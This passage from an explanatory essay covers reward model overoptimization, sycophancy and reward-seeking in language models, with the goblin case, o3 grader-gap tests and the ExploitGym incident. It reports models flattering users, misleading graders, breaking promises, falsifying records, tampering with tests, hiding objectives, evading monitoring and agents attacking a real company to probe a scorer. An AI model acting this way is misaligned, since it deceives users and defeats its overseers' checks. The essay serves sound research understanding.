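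*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied similar methods to OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model read a maze as text and moved one step at a time towards a goal square. The researchers used the model's internal activity to recover a rough map of its position and the goal's, and its moves broadly agreed with this map. Such a map can help researchers tell whether an agent is mistaken about where the goal is or is pursuing something else.

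The researchers also put a useless key in some of the mazes. The model nearly always reached the goal, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. In other mazes, it could choose between two equally short routes, one of which had the key on it, and it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Unlike the agent that hoarded keys, it had not learned this from rewards in the maze. It may have picked this up from text, where keys are usually worth having.

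## Reward models, flattery and ChatGPT's goblins

In CoinRun, the agent earned reward only by touching the coin, which was what its designers wanted. Developers of language models rarely have such a reliable reward. No program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so developers train a reward model on people's judgments and use its scores as the reward. That reward is itself a learned proxy, so training can go wrong even if the language model learns to do exactly what earns the highest score.

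### How a reward model judges what nobody has judged

Training fits a reward model's scores to people's choices between pairs of answers, so that a gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 to a 95% chance. But people can compare only a tiny fraction of possible answers, mostly ones that some language model was already likely to write. The reward model has to extrapolate to all the others. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of length. Suppose the longer answer was better in every pair that people judged. The reward model may learn that longer is always better, and give its highest score to an answer far longer than any people saw. The researchers had seen trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

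Searching for the highest score makes this worse. Even if a reward model overrates answers as often as it underrates them, the highest-scoring answer out of thousands is likely to be one it overrates. As in peak shift, something unlike any training example can get the strongest response.

This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

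### Choosing the best of n answers

Gao and colleagues measured how quickly a reward model stops being a good measure. Doing this with people would have required a huge number of judgments, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from most of these labels. A language model then wrote $n$ answers to each request, and a program kept the one that a small reward model scored highest. The researchers could look up the large model's score for that answer.

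The more answers the program chooses from, the further its choices move from what the language model usually writes. Researchers measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability after selection, the divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the selected answers. For the best of $n$, it is

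$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Let $d$ be the square root of this divergence. The true score, measured from the starting model's average, closely followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ describes how quickly selection improves the answers at first, and $b$ how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, it peaks at $d = 5$, and by $d = 10$ the selected answers are no better than the starting model's average:

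| Answers to choose from | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| about $7 \times 10^{43}$ | 10 | 0 |

The researchers chose their formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. With the values in the table, the true score would peak only after more answers than anyone could sample. A less accurate reward model has a larger $b$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is more than about 0.16, the true score starts to fall before 60,000 answers. In the experiments, $b$ decreased steadily with reward model size.

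Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different formula, $d\,(a - b \log d)$. It moved the language model much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so $d$ is a poor way to compare the two methods. The methods looked similar when the researchers instead plotted the true score against the small reward model's score.

Random error alone cannot explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. When the score rises, the expected quality rises by a fraction

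$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of that amount. If quality and noise vary equally, half of the apparent improvement is real. Selection is then disappointing but never harmful. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where features such as length no longer indicate quality. They add that a system might one day deliberately manipulate its reward model, and that their formulas might then fail.

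The experiment measured only how far a small reward model departs from a large one. The large model is itself an imperfect copy of people's judgments, and those judgments are an imperfect guide to what people want.

### What later work changed

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that answers, as judged by GPT-4, still improve and then get worse as training moves the model away from its starting point. Correcting for answer length did not remove this effect. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well.

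Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the number of comparisons matters. In their mathematical model, the possible improvement over the starting model is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence, which is $d^2$ in the earlier notation. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further from the starting model cannot bring a larger gain, because the comparisons do not contain enough information about which answers are better. For the best of $n$, $K$ is close to $\log n$, so in this model there is little point in choosing from many more answers than there are comparisons.

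They tested the effect of $M$, again using a large reward model in place of people. As the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. By that rule, this 500-fold increase raises the score by only about 40%. Some of their results fit $\log M$ equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$.

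Adding more comparisons of the same kind therefore helps slowly. Comparisons of the answers that the language model has started to give should help more, because the reward model is extrapolating when it scores those answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under some simplifying assumptions, splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds with a new reward model for each would add $b\,d \log k$ to the true score, or about $2.3\,b\,d$ for ten rounds.

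### Searching for the highest score

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for the answers that ten of the best publicly available reward models score highest. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the model.

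Many of the results were sensible. One small model gave its highest score to "LOVE", and another from the same developer gave its highest score to "freedom". But the first model also scored "sonder" above "wonder" and "hope". A writer coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The model also scored "miraculous" above "miracle", although "miraculous" is not a grammatical answer.

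The researchers then used a search program to find high-scoring answers several tokens long. For the same question and the same small model, "LOVE" scored 4.6, but "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after it scored 9.4. Language models use pairs of asterisks to mark bold type, so the model may have been responding to a sign of careful formatting. When the question no longer asked for one word, the search produced an answer that ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scored 9.7, though people would hardly prefer it to a well-written sentence.

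Christian and colleagues call such strings "superstimuli". They resemble the herring gull's large green egg. In both cases, a system that judges ordinary examples fairly well responds most strongly to something that combines several attractive features and was absent while its preferences were forming.

However, the ten reward models differed from one another much more than gulls seem to. In their rankings of about 7,500 things, people and concepts, five put "Unconditional love" first, but one put "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.55, on a scale where 1 means identical order. The correlation with rankings by users of a website that asks people to compare such things was only 0.29. Those users were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures, so some of that difference doesn't come from flaws in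 the models. The differences between the models are more likely to reflect flaws in them, since they all scored well on the same standard test.

Some of the models' disagreements with people were more troubling. The website's users ranked "Black people" at about 200, while the models ranked it at about 6,600 on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appeared disproportionately in the answers that people rejected as harmful. The models would then have learned to treat those words as a sign of harm, even where they were harmless.

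Unlike a gull, which looks for an egg and sits on it, a reward model only scores the answers produced by the language model being trained. The language model is more like a cuckoo, whose chicks exploit another bird's preferences. A gull may never encounter a giant green egg, but reinforcement learning steadily produces whatever the reward model overrates.

The strangest strings are still unlikely to appear in practice. The search program found them by using the reward model's internal calculations to swap tokens, whereas a language model starts from fluent text and developers usually penalise it for moving too far from that starting point. The overrated answers a language model finds will usually be grammatical, and so harder for people to notice.

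### A model that had read about its grader

Unlike a cuckoo, which doesn't know what reed warblers prefer, a language model might learn what its grader prefers from training text about reward models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to use such knowledge.

The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. One was scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even in unsuitable dishes such as an omelette, Anthropic's example. They generated paper abstracts, company memos, a food blog and other documents that described these errors as real discoveries, and continued pretraining Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors and left out the other five.

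The trained model also exploited the remaining five and picked up new ones. In one test, the researchers showed it several news articles, including one about reward models that overrate blocks of computer code, and asked about an unrelated article on solar panels. The model put its answer in a code block. It followed newly reported preferences of reward models more often than those of other groups, such as mathematicians, so it had not simply become more suggestible. The same training without the invented documents produced much less of this behaviour.

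The comparison with animals fails most clearly here, because a cuckoo's ancestors had to benefit from each exaggeration before selection could spread it, while the model could exploit an error it had only read about and never been rewarded for exploiting. It seemed to have learned to do whatever reward models score highly. If it had learned 47 separate habits instead, it would not have exploited the other five errors.

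Marks and colleagues say the model had an *objective*, or alternatively a "drive", meaning that it behaved as if it were pursuing something across many settings, including new ones. The experiment shows that a language model can acquire such an objective, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary training produces one, because the researchers supplied the false information and chose the rewards to match it. They also trained the model to hide what it was doing. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its history. The three with access to its training data found the cause, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a public version for other researchers to study, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

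### Why feedback can teach flattery

The errors in that experiment were fictional, but reward models have real ones. One of the best documented is a preference for answers that agree with the user. AI researchers call the resulting behaviour *sycophancy*.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed people's choices between answers, using data collected by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers labelled the answers with 23 features and calculated how well each feature predicted which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. People also favoured truthful answers, so training on this data rewards both honesty and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

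Later work gives a more favorable picture of the human raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounted for whether the user's claim was valid in three collections of comparisons. The preferred answers agreed with the user slightly more on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so people were often rewarding answers for being right. A reward model without information about whether the user is right may learn to reward agreement instead.

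Even a slight preference can have a large effect after training. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, the ideal result of reinforcement learning is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose that a starting model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and that people prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, a gap of only 0.2 in the score. If $\lambda$ is 1, the trained model agrees 23% of the time. If it is 10, the figure is 65%, and if it is 20, it is 93%. The raters were almost indifferent, but the trained model almost always flatters.

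Measurements suggest that models often agree with users' mistakes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which a user stated a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is X". Seven families of models agreed 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. The models may have learned this from internet text, where people also agree with one another, rather than from human feedback. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites several studies in which some kinds of flattery became stronger after training on human feedback.

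OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal.

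*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had felt the model was slightly "off", but the company released it because users rated it well in trials. Those trials were unlikely to reveal the problem because they measured the same thing as the new reward, users' immediate approval.

### More convincing, but not more correct

Flattery appeals to what users already believe. A model could also learn to persuade people of things they had no opinion about, if its graders cannot tell when it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

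| Task | Change in how often people approved | People's error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, with a reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers became barely more correct, if at all. On the stories, the trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tend to run.

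Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, inspected the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was never given the story. Training could therefore make the answers sound better but could hardly make them more correct.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, complete stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests on people or retrain the models on the other two tasks.

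Wen's team replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that they withheld the story because human graders with little time cannot check long documents either. This reasonably describes some real situations, but the original paper presented its methods as standard, and a developer who noticed that the model could not see the relevant text would normally fix the problem.

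The original experiment is still good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing when neither the model nor the grader can tell what is right. But it is poor evidence that ordinary training on human feedback does this by default. When the truth was available and the grader could check it, the model could earn reward more easily by telling the truth.

### Where the goblins came from

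Flattery and false arguments appeal to obvious weaknesses in human judges, but a reward can also favour something nobody would have thought to look for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several of its models kept mentioning goblins.

OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming, but the increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

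ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". Its instructions told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, it used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions to be playful could explain some of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI compared answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words. The developers had wanted playfulness, and creature metaphors had become a proxy for it.

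The habit did not stay where the developers had rewarded it. They applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. A simple model shows how this could happen. Let the log-odds of a goblin in an answer be

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + g$$

where $c$ depends on the setting and $g$ is a general readiness to mention goblins. If training in one setting raises $g$, it multiplies the odds by the same factor in every setting. A change that takes goblins from 1 to about 3 in every 100 Nerdy answers would also take them from 1 to 3 in every 10,000 ordinary ones. The real network is far more complicated, but the proportional rise is what we should expect if both settings use much of the same machinery.

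A feedback loop probably spread the habit further. Developers often use a model's own answers as examples for later training. Reward made goblins more common in those answers, and training on some of them taught the model to mention goblins even more. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the example data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

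The company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, the developers added an instruction to Codex, their programming tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

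This explanation is convincing, though it comes from OpenAI's own investigation. The reward audit, the concentration in Nerdy answers and the parallel rise elsewhere all support it. A stronger test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and compare how often goblins appear. OpenAI does not report such a test, so it remains unclear how much the reward and the feedback loop each contributed.

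### Whether a goblin habit has a target

ChatGPT's lasting tendency to mention goblins counts as a drive in the broad sense. It was good evidence that something had rewarded talk of goblins, though not that goblins exist. OpenAI's investigators inferred the cause from the habit, much as a biologist can infer from an animal's drive that acting on it was once beneficial.

It is harder to say what the drive is about. As with the frog and the fly, several descriptions fit the history. The model might be producing the word "goblin", odd creatures in general, playful metaphors or whatever scores well for nerdiness. The habit includes trolls and pigeons, so it is broader than one word. The model's mentions of frogs were mostly legitimate, which suggests that the habit is narrower than all animals. Playfulness also seems too broad, because the model could have been playful in many other ways.

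On David Papineau's account of desire, the drive's function would be an effect that helped it earn reward, perhaps making an answer seem playful. Mentioning a goblin in a serious bug report would then be an error, like the frog's snap at a pellet. On J. T. Whyte's account, whatever satisfies a drive must also quiet it for a while. Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that writing about one goblin makes the next less likely.

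Neither account gives a good reason to think that the model was trying to bring anything about. A system that wanted to talk about goblins might steer conversations toward them or look for ways around a ban, but OpenAI describes nothing like that. The goblins appeared as metaphors in answers to other questions. We would expect this from a habit of style, which needs a cause but no goal beyond the words themselves.

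Flattery is a less clear case. A flattering answer depends on the user's opinion, so the model must at least keep track of what the user believes. It could be agreeing out of habit or trying to win approval, and either would lead it to agree with a user who is wrong about a date. But if the model learned that a particular user gives low ratings to people who agree with him, it would stop agreeing with him only if it were trying to win approval.

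## Language models that try to please a grader

To test whether a model flatters out of habit or to win approval, researchers can change what it believes about its grader and check whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety lab Apollo Research, developed a measurement based on this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

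When some researchers call a model reward-seeking, they count the monitors that watch it after release among its graders, even though a monitor may never change the model's weights.

Training cannot easily remove such a drive. Moving the coin in a few training levels made the CoinRun agent much less likely to miss it, but there may be no equivalent for reward-seeking. A model that correctly guesses the grader's preferences gets at least as much reward as one that does what the developers want, and more when the grader is mistaken. It gets less only when it guesses wrongly, and Højmark and colleagues worry that penalising those mistakes would just make it better at guessing.

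### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

One way to test whether a model is trying to please a grader is to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. This can fail with capable models, which may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that, so its answer alone would make it look loyal to users.

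Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on fictional documents, much as Marks and colleagues did with their invented errors in reward models. A language model wrote about 4,600 articles, memos, textbook passages and other texts for each belief. These texts describe what somebody prefers but never show an AI system acting on that preference, so they give the model being tested no example to imitate.

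The preferences concern matters of taste in Python programming: whether to build a list with an ordinary loop or a one-line expression called a list comprehension, whether to put text in single or double quotes, and whether code should recover from an error or stop as soon as one occurs. The researchers chose these features because neither option is more correct than the other, so a model has little reason to switch apart from the preference.

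Teaching the model a single belief is not enough. If it learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, the researchers taught a model that European law required comprehensions. They had previously trained this model to please OpenAI's leadership, and it concluded that the leadership must endorse the law. The final version of the test therefore puts two authorities in conflict:

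1. Choose a feature, such as comprehensions, and an authority to compare with the grader, such as users.
2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
3. Train another copy on documents in which the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

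The difference between the copies is the *grader gap*:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the share of solutions that have the feature $f$. The grader $G$ prefers $f$ in the first copy's documents and $\neg f$ in the second copy's, while the other authority $D$ always prefers the opposite of what $G$ prefers. The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the other authority, and zero for one that writes loops regardless of what either prefers.

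*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, includes an example of the behaviour they wanted to measure. The prompt asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number but also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. The model may also have treated the stray data partly as an instruction. The test with two copies avoids this problem because the prompt doesn't mention the grader's preference.

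### How the gap grew during o3's training

The researchers applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3. All four came from a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers compared four authorities, namely the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They expected the law to matter least to a model writing code. With three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions for each, they trained 36 copies of every checkpoint.

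Averaged over 14 kinds of programming task, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever authority opposed the grader. When the conflict was between two of the other authorities, the gap between them changed comparatively little. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning had not simply made o3 better at absorbing the documents or more obedient to any authority they mentioned. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on some other tasks, including longer programming exercises.

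A preference for double quotes is harmless, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

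| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise are the number of promises broken for each one kept. The model's belief that the grader rewarded finishing multiplied these odds by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one.

The late checkpoint broke promises at about the same high rate before it read the documents, so they had not taught it to do so. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. The copy that learned this kept its promise nine times out of ten, although in its documents OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only this copy would have thought it trustworthy. The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one on a second task, which pressured the model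 to falsify records.

### Whether the gap measures reward-seeking

Nobody knows in advance how reward-seeking o3 is, so the researchers also tested models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the test correctly identified whom each model was trained to please every time. For example, the grader-pleasing model showed an 81-point gap between the grader and users on comprehensions.

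The user-pleasing model did less well, leaning slightly towards the grader on three of the four kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues blame the model rather than the test, because gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users had worked least well. This is plausible, especially since the training did move the gap towards users. But a test slightly biased towards the grader would give the same result.

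The more convincing check used two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained them on programming problems that automatic tests scored, and both had learned to tamper with the tests instead of solving the problems. These are the average gaps on comprehensions against the three other authorities:

| Model | Before training to reward-hack | After |
|---|---|---|
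| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster, and the test result matched it. The test's documents did not mention tampering, and comprehensions are unrelated to tampering, so the models had learned something more general than a trick for passing tests.

Reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model might skip every difficult test out of habit, without any concept of a grader, and a reward-seeking model might never cheat if its grader is careful.

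The evidence of growth during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. Small differences between the documents could also favour one authority, so a change in the gap is more reliable than the size of any one gap. The 33-point gap for gpt-oss-120b before Redwood's training suggests that a released model can favour the grader, but part of that gap could come from the documents.

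A small gap is also hard to interpret, because models sometimes fail to recall the documents during complicated tasks, and a future model may realise that somebody has implanted its beliefs. The test also cannot show why a model wants approval. It might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to stop developers from changing some other goal.

### Thinking about graders in writing

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and some mention graders in it unprompted. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of what it calls *metagaming*, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. The word comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge their characters could not have.

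Metagaming became more common during the same stretch of o3's training, both in tests of ability and in tests of whether the model would misbehave. In the misbehavior tests, the model said that somebody was testing its alignment in 2% of runs at the start and 20.6% at the end, though its training had included no such tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise in metagaming, which also occurred on a task where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

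As training went on, the model also searched its surroundings more often for a grader it assumed was there. It began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it.

One experiment suggests that this reasoning responds to incentives. The researchers told the model that it was taking a test and would not be released if it scored above a certain threshold, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. The model reasoned more and more about the evaluation during training. When they instead told it that it would not be released if it scored *below* the threshold, this reasoning did not increase.

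Metagaming and misconduct do not always change together. In a task about hiding answers from a safety board, the model reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misconduct ended about where it began. Later safety training had mixed effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming on the record-falsifying task fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On the task that rewarded doing badly, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The large fall in metagaming is ambiguous, because the model may have stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them.

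Some metagaming also appears in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and in about 0.01% of a sample of its own staff's conversations with Codex, its programming tool. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in real use.

These figures cover only what models write down. Højmark and colleagues cite a study in which Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A model can notice a grader without trying to please it, but a count based on written reasoning will miss some cases of both.

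### Real graders and imaginary checks

A model that works for reward in an ordinary conversation may seem to be seeking something that isn't there. Once developers have fixed its weights, it receives no reward that could strengthen or weaken what it has just done. It would then resemble Lorenz's starling, which hunted flies in a room that had none.

However, there are other things the model might regard as graders. Users click thumbs-up buttons, developers run automatic monitors, and some conversations may become training data for later models. OpenAI could count the cases in ChatGPT only because something was checking the model's reasoning for signs of metagaming, so a model that suspected it was being monitored would have been right, even if it was wrong about being in a test.

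Whether a model's drive to please a grader has a real target depends on what the drive is for. An ordinary conversation usually has nothing to satisfy a drive for a high score on the present task, but there may well be someone watching who could satisfy a drive for approval. OpenAI found that o3's reasoning used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, so the model's own words may not show which drive it has.

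We can infer from the model's drive to please a grader that it has dealt with graders before, but not that one is present now. Graders scored its work throughout reinforcement learning, and its concern with them grew over the same period. Similarly, we can infer from the squirrels' defences that their ancestors met snakes.

A model can also be right that a grader exists and wrong about what it checks. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave outside investigators access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, an independent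 organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark. They soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they had concluded from reading the benchmark's paper that the scorer would also check how they got their answers. They spent days looking for ways around this check, and the attack grew out of that work. Its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation reports that learning how the scorer worked was also the most common reason agents gave for joining.

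The agents attacked a real company for information about one of the scorer's checks, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never switched that check on. The rest of the scorer was real, and the answers the agents already had would have passed.

The agents don't fully fit the description of reward-seekers. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score would not normally do this. Some also seemed inclined to help other agents simply because they regarded them as peers. But the agents that recruited the volunteers looked for those with little left to lose, such as agents that had nearly used up their budgets.

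The evidence about motive comes from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that caused their behaviour. The investigators also relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, because there was far too much text for three people to read. Still, the agents' concern with the scorer shows in their actions as well as their writing, since they could have stopped within hours if they had wanted only correct answers.

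### When no grader is in view

Højmark and colleagues warn that without a grader, nothing ties a reward-seeker's behaviour to what its developers intend. Their test cannot show how a reward-seeker behaves in that case, because it varies the grader's criteria but not whether a grader is present. An experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 gives some evidence about this.

Anthropic trained a large model called Hacker-Opus on 80 environments from its real training programme that it knew a model could cheat in. Developers normally try to find and fix such environments. The experiment was meant to approximate a training run in which they had made little effort to do so.

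Hacker-Opus learned to cheat, and its misconduct went far beyond what training had rewarded. In simulations based on recent security incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, it attacked outside companies to get an answer key, even after describing its target as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, evade monitoring so that it could cheat, and give advice on biological weapons when a grader seemed to want it. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score well. The version Anthropic started training from never made an unauthorised attack in these simulations.

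Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or when no misconduct would earn a high reward. Anthropic found no evidence that the model tried to protect itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task it was working on.

This is more reassuring than Højmark and colleagues' warning in one respect, because the reward-seeking model did not become erratic or hostile when it had no reward to seek. It seems to have fallen back on the behaviour it had learned earlier, which suggests that the drive for reward had not replaced its other tendencies. But it is also worrying that a model like this one can easily pass the usual tests of a model's character, which often have no obvious grader and no reward for misconduct. One of the Anthropic researchers wrote that it was very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that anything was wrong.

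The comparison with the starting version is good evidence that training on these environments caused the misconduct. Anthropic tentatively suggests that reward hacking in training also contributed to the real incidents. This is plausible because Hacker-Opus behaved so similarly, but a cause that can produce such behaviour may not be what produced it at another company.

### Cheating in tests and in daily use

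How often a released model cheats can also depend on the setting. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Yet the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who used the model almost every day, could not recall it cheating on his work. He argued that a model that treated every request as a test to beat would be nearly useless, because it would keep searching for answer keys that did not exist.

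To explain this, he distinguished two kinds of behaviour that training can produce. A *reflex* stays the same whatever the model learns about its situation, while *flexible reward pursuit* changes as the model learns what will earn reward. His main example of a reflex was the writing style of Claude Fable 5. A user can convince the model that its stylistic habits are annoying, and it can explain why they annoy this user, but it keeps writing the same way. If it were trying to please the user, or even a judge who cared about the user, it would stop.

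To hack a company, by contrast, an agent has to pursue its goal flexibly, noticing when an attempt fails, working out why and trying something else. Nostalgebraist suggested that models do this only in situations that look like graded tasks. He compared them to a person who studied to the marking scheme at school but does not look for one at work. On this view, the unwanted behaviour people see in daily use consists almost entirely of reflexes.

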